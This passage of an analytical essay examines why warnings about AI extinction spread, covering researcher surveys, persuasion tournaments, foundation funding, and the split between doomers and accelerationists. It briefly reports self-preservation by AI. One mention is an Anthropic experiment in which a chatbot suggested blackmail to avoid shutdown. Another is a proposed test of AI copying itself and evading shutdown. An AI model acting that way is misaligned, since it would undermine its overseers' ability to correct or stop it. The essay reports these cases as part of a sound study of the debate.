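A change in who replied could also have produced it. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, down from 15%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. For example, if half the field would say 5% and the other half 30%, an increase in the more worried half's share of respondents from 46% to 53% would raise the mean from 16.6% to 18.2% without anyone changing their mind. The survey probably also underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, which had been publishing less at the conferences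 from which AI Impacts recruited.

Respondents still disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures of 1%, 10% and 25% for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The middle half covered 24 points, compared with 19 for the general question in 2023. Several famous people had given 10% as their number by then, but respondents had not all settled on it, since a quarter were at 1% or below. Hanania concluded that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts can't agree on anything.

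If the rise was real, most explanations don't fit its timing well. A fast information cascade should have raised anonymous answers by October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. A purely reputational cascade should not have raised them, and it should have weakened in 2024, when people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the public argument.

New evidence is a better explanation for the rise in p(doom), because AI continued to improve and the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. But if new evidence caused the rise, it is unclear why p(doom) rose with this five-year shift but not with the previous 13-year one. Perhaps the later models gave researchers more reason to doubt that people could control them, or perhaps the difference between the two survey years was partly chance.

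Slow diffusion could also explain the delay. A researcher might hear of Hinton's warning in May 2023, dismiss it, and be persuaded only a year later, after reading the arguments because a student wants to work on AI safety. Another might gradually become more worried because more colleagues are, which would be a delayed form of copying. The field was also gaining new members, and people who chose it after ChatGPT may have been more worried than those already there.

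Researchers' views on the pace of AI development suggest that a minority had become more worried. Between the two surveys, the share who would be most optimistic if progress were "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, while the total who preferred any slower pace stayed at about a third.

The results came out 21 months after the survey, in the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Readers could easily have taken them as a reaction to his warning or to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the respondents could not have known about either. Portfolio stated the age of the data and used them to argue that the wave of warnings was more than a media panic, because experts had been uncertain for years. The surveys show that the concern was old, but they don't explain why it suddenly received so much attention in September 2026.

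### How well researchers know the arguments

Slow diffusion is more plausible if many researchers had not yet heard important arguments. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the term for the argument Hinton used, that getting more control helps with almost any goal.

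Most of Field's respondents still thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with the safety concepts he asked about. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities.

One interpretation is that the arguments are persuasive but many sceptics have not encountered them. But worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and someone unconvinced by the first few articles may never learn the vocabulary. Some researchers may also know the idea but not its name. Field's survey cannot separate these explanations because he measured familiarity and concern at the same time. It does show that some experts had formed opinions about the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

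### Debates designed to change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people hear the arguments in detail. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations.

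The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Seven participants answered exactly zero. Of the remaining forecasters, one in twenty gave a chance of about one in a million or less, and one in twenty gave 37% or more.

Participants could see how much their opponents disagreed with them, so under a simple averaging model their estimates should have converged. They may have given each other's judgement little weight, perhaps because superforecasters doubted that AI experts were good at predicting and AI experts doubted that superforecasters understood the technology. Unlike people in the classic cascade model, participants could also read the reasoning behind each estimate.

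The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In this "adversarial collaboration", 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks in spring 2023 to find the source of their disagreement. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

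The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, although they had spent two months discussing AI risk while GPT-4 was new and famous scientists were warning about it. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a catastrophe might come and how hard it would be for AI to kill nearly everyone this century.

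They also looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. One of the best was an independent test showing that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap. People with such different ideas of how the world works can see the same test result and still disagree about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a later example, from a panel of forecasters in 2026. Those who expected early government restrictions took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

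These exercises count against the idea that hearing alarming opinions is enough to raise someone's p(doom). But the adversarial collaboration had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and people with firm opinions are the hardest to influence. A programmer with no settled view who saw Hinton on the news might have been swayed much more.

### Who gives the numbers

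In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the wider effort to prevent human extinction gave a median p(doom) of 25%. They were attending a summit on the subject and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their estimates differed from those of ordinary AI researchers, which shows how much survey results depend on who is asked.

| Group | When asked | Deadline | Median | Mean |
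|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | More than two years after the October 2023 survey | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |

All four groups estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. A reporter who called randomly chosen conference authors in late 2024 and then switched to people at the summit would have heard the typical p(doom) rise from 10% to 25%, even if nobody had changed their estimate. The effect of selection could be smaller than this, because AI improved in the 14 months between the surveys, which may have raised estimates. However, the safety leaders' question covered only outcomes before a set date, which should have lowered their answers.

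The leaders may also be right and the conference authors wrong, since the leaders have probably spent more time on the question than most AI researchers. But many of the leaders were worried before they chose the work, so their high median is weak evidence that studying AI risk makes people more worried.

The Harvard audience gave even higher numbers before hearing anything at the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the audience and AI researchers to the fact that attendees had chosen to come. It also mentions AI progress since 2023 and differences in the question. Attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number, and their question added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI.

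Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. The 5% estimate in the AI Impacts surveys might therefore have been lower with a different introduction. Comparisons between years are safer because the wording stayed the same.

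Selection bias is even stronger in interviews with company employees. In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who had once refused to give a p(doom), put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania reported that Palisade had recruited people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented, all of which Palisade acknowledged.

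Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These results cannot show whether p(doom) had risen since December 2024, because the sample was small, a "major risk" need not mean extinction, and respondents rated plausibility rather than giving probabilities.

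The estimates of extinction risk also come from people who were asked about it. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This does not contradict the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which they may see every week. But a reporter who asked the open question would hear about extinction from about 3% of researchers, while one who asked for a p(doom) would get an estimate from nearly everyone who answered.

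## Funders and advocacy organisations

The same foundation gave grants to AI Impacts, which surveyed thousands of researchers about extinction risk from AI, and to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which collected signatures for the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the pause letter, had received a very large donation two years before the letter. Critics argued that a few rich donors had used their money to put the fear of extinction on the political agenda.

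### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the organisation had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. The table lists some of its grants to organisations involved in the events of 2023.

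| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | General support |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| By 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million | Launch of a think tank at Georgetown University |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| June 2022 | AI Impacts | $364,893 | General support |
| 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million | First group of policy fellows |
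| November 2022 | CAIS | $5,160,000 | General support |
| April 2023 | CAIS | $4,025,729 | General support |
| April 2023 | RAND Corporation, a think tank | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| August 2023 | AI Impacts | $345,000 | Survey of AI researchers |
| October 2023 | CAIS | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of costs |

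The figures for OpenAI and the Washington organisations come from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The rest come from the funders' own databases. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* dates CAIS's largest grant to the month ChatGPT was released. The next grant came a month before the extinction statement. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, from the couple's foundation, lists advocacy among CAIS's activities. Open Philanthropy also gave CAIS $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a technical workshop and competition prizes.

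The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX made the payments between May and September, before it went bankrupt. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that the exchange's new management told a court CAIS had refused to account for them voluntarily. CAIS declared total revenue of $6.66 million for 2022, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. It therefore can't have counted both the FTX money and the November grant in full as income that year, and adding the two may overstate what it had to spend.

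AI Impacts received much less. Its June 2022 grant came in the same summer as the survey behind the claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a later grant for the next survey, which found that researchers' estimates of extinction risk had hardly changed.

FLI's money came mostly from Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder. In May 2021 he gave it Shiba Inu cryptocurrency that he had apparently received days before. FLI valued the gift at $665.8 million (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). Tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show that FLI had received less than $500,000 in contributions the previous year. They also show about $214 million in losses on asset sales in 2021 and 2022, so FLI never had the full amount to spend.

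The same filings show expenses of $379 million in 2022, but this was not a campaign budget. FLI told Bordelon that it had moved the "vast majority" of the gift to a donor-advised fund and other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, FLI spent $16.3 million, including $180,000 on lobbying Congress. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and states that he has no role in FLI's decisions. FLI also refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence.

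### Fellows in Washington

Politico's investigation was mainly about Horizon, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon was using Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

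American law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies that new laws would affect. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on the company's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction risk would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

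Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it had no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it said it did not expect any particular worldview. The Senate offices that answered Politico said that senators made their own decisions or that the fellows had limited or supervised roles. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

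Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" was an overstatement, since Politico had found many of the fellows' placements listed on Horizon's own website. Horizon did not tell Politico how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Horizon had received millions more from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which many wealthy technologists give.

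The investigation is better evidence of how Congress came to discuss extinction than of why scientists began to warn of it. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed contacts a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff. Four weeks later Altman publicly proposed licences to the Senate. In September Alstott testified about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney may have been responding to good arguments about biological weapons, but he heard them partly because a foundation had funded work on the subject. RAND denied that the grants had influenced its recommendations.

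### What money can do in a cascade

Collecting signatures costs little. FLI approached researchers directly, and the extinction statement is one sentence on a web page. The main expense is a permanent staff who can draft a text, check names and answer reporters at short notice. FLI paid its executives and other employees about $0.2 million in 2021 and $2.1 million in 2022, so it had built up a much larger staff before ChatGPT drew public attention to their work.

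Donors can also pay for contact with the press. Open Philanthropy funded an AI Safety Communications Centre, which Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* describes as connecting journalists to AI safety experts. Polls can also keep a claim in the news, because they give reporters something to write about when there is no new model or incident. Matsakis reported that the AI Policy Institute, which launched in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, had its research and polling featured in Axios, Vox and many other outlets within two months.

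Funding can change what politicians hear even if it changes no one's mind and every expert is sincere. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts fear extinction, and a foundation pays ten of those 20 to each brief politicians ten times a year. The other 90 experts each give one briefing a year. Politicians then hear 190 briefings, and 110 of them (58%) come from worried experts, although only 20% of the experts are worried.

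A shared funder can also make opinions look more independent than they are. Alstott testified alongside Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, and Open Philanthropy had given millions to both men's employers. CSET said it had complete control over its research, and some of its staff emphasised present harms. Still, two witnesses supported by the same foundation are weaker evidence of widespread concern than two chosen without regard to their interest in the subject.

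FLI and CAIS are availability entrepreneurs in Kuran and Sunstein's sense. AI Impacts fits the label less well, because it mostly measures opinion and also publishes results that don't help the case for concern about AI risk. The label also fits opponents who publicise the dangers of regulation. An availability entrepreneur can still be sincere. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who sits on FLI's board, had invested in Anthropic and DeepMind, yet said on a podcast in November 2023 that safety research was "not going to be there in time" and that he would now concentrate on regulation.

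Sincere campaigners can still be careless. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) accused Tristan Harris of taking up AI because it was getting more attention than social media. When the journalist Kara Swisher pointed out that the "half of AI researchers" figure came from about 150 answers to one question, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast says he used the figure again weeks later in a New York Times essay. But its chronology is muddled, because it also puts his talk a month after the pause letter, and the essay appeared before the letter was public.

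### Funding as an explanation

If funding produced the warnings, the people who depended on it should have spoken first and most often. The organisers of both collective texts did depend on it, which supports this explanation. Hinton's case counts against it, because his income came from Google until May 2023, which made it harder for him to speak. Funding also can't easily explain why so many conference authors gave substantial probabilities of extremely bad outcomes in the anonymous AI Impacts surveys.

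Donors also tend to choose people who already agree with them. A grant to a researcher who has feared AI for ten years helps the researcher reach more people, but it did not cause the fear. Funding could still have influenced Hinton indirectly. His argument about machines seeking control came from AI safety researchers, and donors may have helped keep their field going until he had his own reasons to take the argument seriously.

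Funding does not explain the timing of the warnings well. Open Philanthropy had supported AI Impacts since 2016 and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology since its launch in 2019, and the Future of Life Institute received a very large donation in 2021, but the wave of warnings came only in 2023. The effective altruism movement had also just lost FTX, one of its biggest backers. If donations determined the level of alarm, losing FTX should have reduced it. Donors probably made the 2023 campaigns faster and larger, but something else must explain why so many people were ready to sign that spring.

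### Did companies promote the fear for profit?

A separate accusation is that AI companies encouraged talk of extinction for commercial gain. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives drew attention to a future catastrophe so that discrimination and deepfakes would seem minor and only the makers of AI would seem able to control it. Part of his evidence is a change in official language. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but in September 2023 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the American companies' voluntary rules.

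The same sequence would fit a politician who had read the statement and believed it. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but CAIS organised it. He does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how powerful the story was and used it.

Licensing gives the accusation a more specific mechanism. If a licence costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $1 billion spends 1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Raji and Melanie Mitchell both warned that licences could protect the leading companies from competition in this way. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them and leave smaller ones alone. Both views could be right, depending on which models require a licence. A start-up making a modest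 product might not need one, but it would need one to build a rival to GPT-4.

Not all the companies wanted licences, though. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners", and Bordelon reported that Meta and IBM were spending heavily against strict safety rules. According to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*, OpenAI's licensing proposal had disappeared from its public advocacy by early 2025. That August, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, a new super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that opposes most AI safety regulation.

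Commercial motives may have affected what executives asked for in 2023 more than what they believed. Some had expressed the fear of extinction long before they could gain from it. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave his estimate in 2011, when no government was proposing to license AI models. OpenAI's president has paid to fight people who spread this fear, which would be odd if talk of extinction reliably kept regulators away and competitors down. A more cynical reading is that OpenAI talked about catastrophe while this was useful and stopped when it wasn't. Anthropic continued to support stricter rules, and the journalist Molly White sees the two companies as competitors, each pushing for the regulation it prefers.

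### From elite institutions to paid creators

For about a decade, donors worried about AI mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. By April 2026, some of the groups they supported were paying people with large online audiences, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported. FLI had funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required experienced creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had already begun making grants to the video channel Kurzgesagt in December 2021, though these were for video production in general.

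FLI increased its publicity budget after spending about $1.9 million on media and outreach in 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $5.8 million for marketing and communications, out of total spending of $46.2 million. Nearly all of FLI's income that year came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director.

Paying other creators can greatly increase an advocacy group's audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video that it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Creators also learn which version of a claim attracts the most viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to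 avoid a shutdown. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Opponents of regulation use the same method with more money. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 and that its offshoot, Build American AI, paid influencers to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.

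Creators don't necessarily share the views of the organisations that sponsor them. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Green said he took a variety of views on AI seriously, but personally leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

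## The split into doomers and accelerationists

Some people who heard the warnings of 2023 became more outspoken in rejecting them, whereas a cascade that spread only alarm would have moved opinion in one direction. By December the press was describing a quarrel between "doomers", who feared extinction, and "accelerationists", who wanted AI developed as fast as possible. Other critics thought both sides were neglecting the harm AI was already doing.

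### Effective accelerationism

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The movement's name plays on effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the reception was mixed, and several people asked what e/acc was.

Two months later the movement's founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), explained their thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that life arose because matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They concluded that civilisation should keep growing and using more energy, with AI as the means. Supporters generally consider the risk of extinction negligible, and think competing companies would handle it better than governments if it were real. In December 2023 Forbes identified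 Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

The founders of e/acc can't have been reacting to the pause letter or to Hinton, but many of their later supporters could have been. Well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Adding the label, like signing an open letter, is a public yes-or-no act that reveals little about a person's reasons.

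### Andreessen and LeCun

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, published his 7,000-word reply to the warnings on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as quoted in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). By his own account, he was responding to what other people were saying about AI rather than to anything new he had learned about the technology.

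Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the alarm a moral panic, which he defined as a "social contagion". He argued that AI is only mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more alive than a toaster. This doesn't answer Hinton, whose argument requires only that a machine pursue the tasks people give it and that gaining control helps with those tasks. Andreessen's complaint that people worried about AI offered no testable hypothesis was stronger, although forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had been looking for such tests that spring.

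Much of Andreessen's essay is about motives. Economists use the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the alliance behind American Prohibition, which religious reformers supported from conviction and smugglers for profit. Andreessen cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protective regulation as the bootleggers. He also wrote that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that AI risk had become a cult. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that calling people cultists did not answer the question.

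Andreessen applied "doomer" to people who feared extinction, people worried about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expected AI to destroy jobs. That usage was broad enough to include Emily Bender, who ridiculed the extinction statement. The word reached the business press at once, in the headline of an article by Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*.

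In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as names for the same campaign against technology, and put the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints". Fortune (2023) described the manifesto and his earlier essay as largely attacks on his ideological opponents, and said the manifesto took the earlier essay's themes to "new extremes".

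Yann LeCun also opposed the warnings, but his argument depended on dangerous AI being far away and on engineers being able to fix problems as they build it, rather than on thermodynamics. In reply to the extinction statement, he wrote on Twitter that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe when nobody had a design for even dog-level AI. In June he told reporters in Paris that fears of a threat to humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", according to the BBC, and compared the safety question to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

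By October LeCun was also criticising people's conduct, accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He told Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to those who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun's employer, Meta, released its models openly and would have lost from such a ban, but he had also disagreed with Hinton about machine dominance on scientific grounds.

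### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, so reporters could easily present the dispute as a fight between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates the phrase "effective accelerationism" entering the mainstream to this episode. In early December the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against applying the movement's attitude to AI.

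The crisis may have had little to do with either camp. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, wrote that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety. Summarizing a law firm's review in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Shear had less reason to hide a dispute about safety, since he had himself called for slower progress. Many newspaper readers therefore learned about the two camps from a poor example of their disagreement.

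### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way on a subject to lean further that way after discussing it together. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans, first alone, then after a group discussion. The students' mildly favourable view of de Gaulle became more favourable after the discussion, and their mildly unfavourable view of Americans became more hostile.

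Cass Sunstein, Kuran's co-author on availability cascades, later ran an experiment with David Schkade and Reid Hastie using small groups from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing subjects such as climate change, people in Boulder became more liberal and people in Colorado Springs more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Opinions within most of the groups also became more alike.

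One explanation is that people hear a one-sided sample of arguments. Suppose five people lean towards worry about AI. Each knows two arguments for danger and one against, and no two people know the same argument. Everyone starts with a p(doom) of 5%, and each argument multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Alone, each person reaches about 7%. Once the five share their arguments, they have ten for danger and five against, and they all reach 29%. Five sceptics with the opposite mix of arguments each reach about 3% alone and 0.7% after sharing. If all ten people shared their arguments, the arguments would cancel out and everyone would return to 5%.

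Each person in this example responds to real arguments but mistakenly treats what their friends happen to know as a fair sample. Reputation can have a similar effect, because a member who wants the group's approval has a reason to be slightly more committed than average.

Applied to AI, group polarisation predicts two clusters of estimates of AI risk, one high and one low. It also predicts that people's estimates move towards their camp's cluster after they join. An information cascade across the whole profession would instead produce one cluster around the best-known estimates.

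### Looking for two clusters

Anonymous surveys give little support to the prediction that ordinary researchers would polarise. If they had, the spread of answers in the AI Impacts surveys should have widened between 2022 and 2023, but it did not. In December 2024, many estimates still fell in the middle range, which would have been nearly empty if researchers had split into two well-separated camps. However, most of these researchers probably belonged to neither camp, so the surveys could easily have missed a split among a few hundred active Twitter users.

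The estimates that public figures give in interviews look more divided, but the hosts' preference for contrasting guests could explain that.

Severin Field's survey of AI experts found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. The experts were grouped by their opinions about AI, not by their probability estimates. Field surveyed them only once, so he could not show that the groups had drifted apart.

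Even if people's estimates of extinction risk perfectly matched their camps, that would not prove that joining a camp had changed anyone's mind. A programmer who already thinks extinction is absurd may join the accelerationists for that reason. The AI Impacts surveys can't show whether joining changed people's estimates, because they didn't track individuals over time or record their camps. A map of who follows whom on Twitter could show how rarely the camps spoke to each other, but researchers would also need dated estimates from the same people before and after they joined.

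Labels can produce an apparent split without changing any beliefs. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers put p(doom) near zero, 60 put it between 2% and 20%, and 20 put it above 50%. One side may call someone who says 5% a doomer, while the other calls them complacent. If this deters 50 of the 60 from speaking, and everyone at the extremes speaks, the public hears 20 low estimates, ten moderate ones and 20 high ones, even though most of the researchers hold moderate views.

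Some people still took a middle position. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto with a proposal he called "d/acc", a new name that avoided both the doomer and accelerationist labels. The "d" stood mainly for defence. He wanted to accelerate technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, while being more careful with superintelligence.

### Andreessen on availability cascades

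Andreessen knew the theory that this kind of alarm could spread socially. He recommended Kuran and Sunstein's paper on Twitter on 5 April 2022, and in his essay *Availability Cascades* he called the paper's idea the most important he had come across in 20 years. The essay doesn't mention AI. He probably wrote it no later than early 2023, because a reply in PicoBlog's *Marc Andreessen on Availability Cascades* refers to Kazuo Ueda, who took office that April, as the new head of the Bank of Japan.

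In the essay, Andreessen argued that activists, experts, professors and nonprofits all try to start cascades. He included start-up founders, whose job is to get everybody talking about their product, and described his own post as an attempt to start a cascade about cascades. By this definition, he was an availability entrepreneur when he promoted AI, as the Future of Life Institute was when it warned of AI's dangers. His manifesto invites readers to "become our allies" and lists accounts to follow and books to read, but it offers little evidence that AI is safe.

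The growth of e/acc also fits the theory reasonably well. Followers could see that rich and successful investors had put the label in their profiles, and could copy them because the investors seemed likely to be right or because their approval was useful. It is unknown how many joined for these reasons. People may also have joined because ChatGPT impressed them and they wanted more of it, which would be a response to evidence.

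In his own essay, Andreessen warns readers not to judge a topic's importance by whether there is a cascade or how big it is. He partly followed that advice in June 2023, when he granted that a moral panic may begin with a legitimate concern. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did not follow it. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he blamed a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" in which companies and commentators compete for attention with frightening stories. He didn't ask whether the warnings were right, "since they are not". Such a cycle might explain why people heard so many warnings, but he needed a separate argument to show that they were false.

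According to the reply on PicoBlog, most cascades now stay within one or two subcultures, and Silicon Valley alone has several. If so, alarm could have spread among people who read LessWrong while optimism spread among people who followed Beff Jezos. Each cascade would have made views within its own group more alike and widened the gap between the two groups.

### The critics of both camps

Some of the strongest objections to extinction talk came from people who also distrusted the AI industry. The pause letter had cited a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. Within days of the letter's release, the paper's listed authors replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. In a later tweet about "AI bros", which Goudarzi quoted, Bender also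 objected to wasteful energy use, the spread of bias and the pollution of public information.

Lazar and colleagues argued in more detail that long before an AI system could go rogue, reckless or malicious people would use AI to do similar damage. They also thought that technology has mostly been dangerous because its owners used it to gain wealth and power. In their view, the executives who signed the extinction statement were in the best position to do this. These executives wanted to sell a dangerous technology and also "be trusted as the firefighters", and the regulation they proposed would strengthen them further.

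They then told the signatories that the companies should close their data centres at once if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If such systems are still far off, they argued, harms that are already happening should come first. Goudarzi similarly asked why companies kept releasing a technology they feared, and Andreessen told readers to watch what AI builders did rather than what they said.

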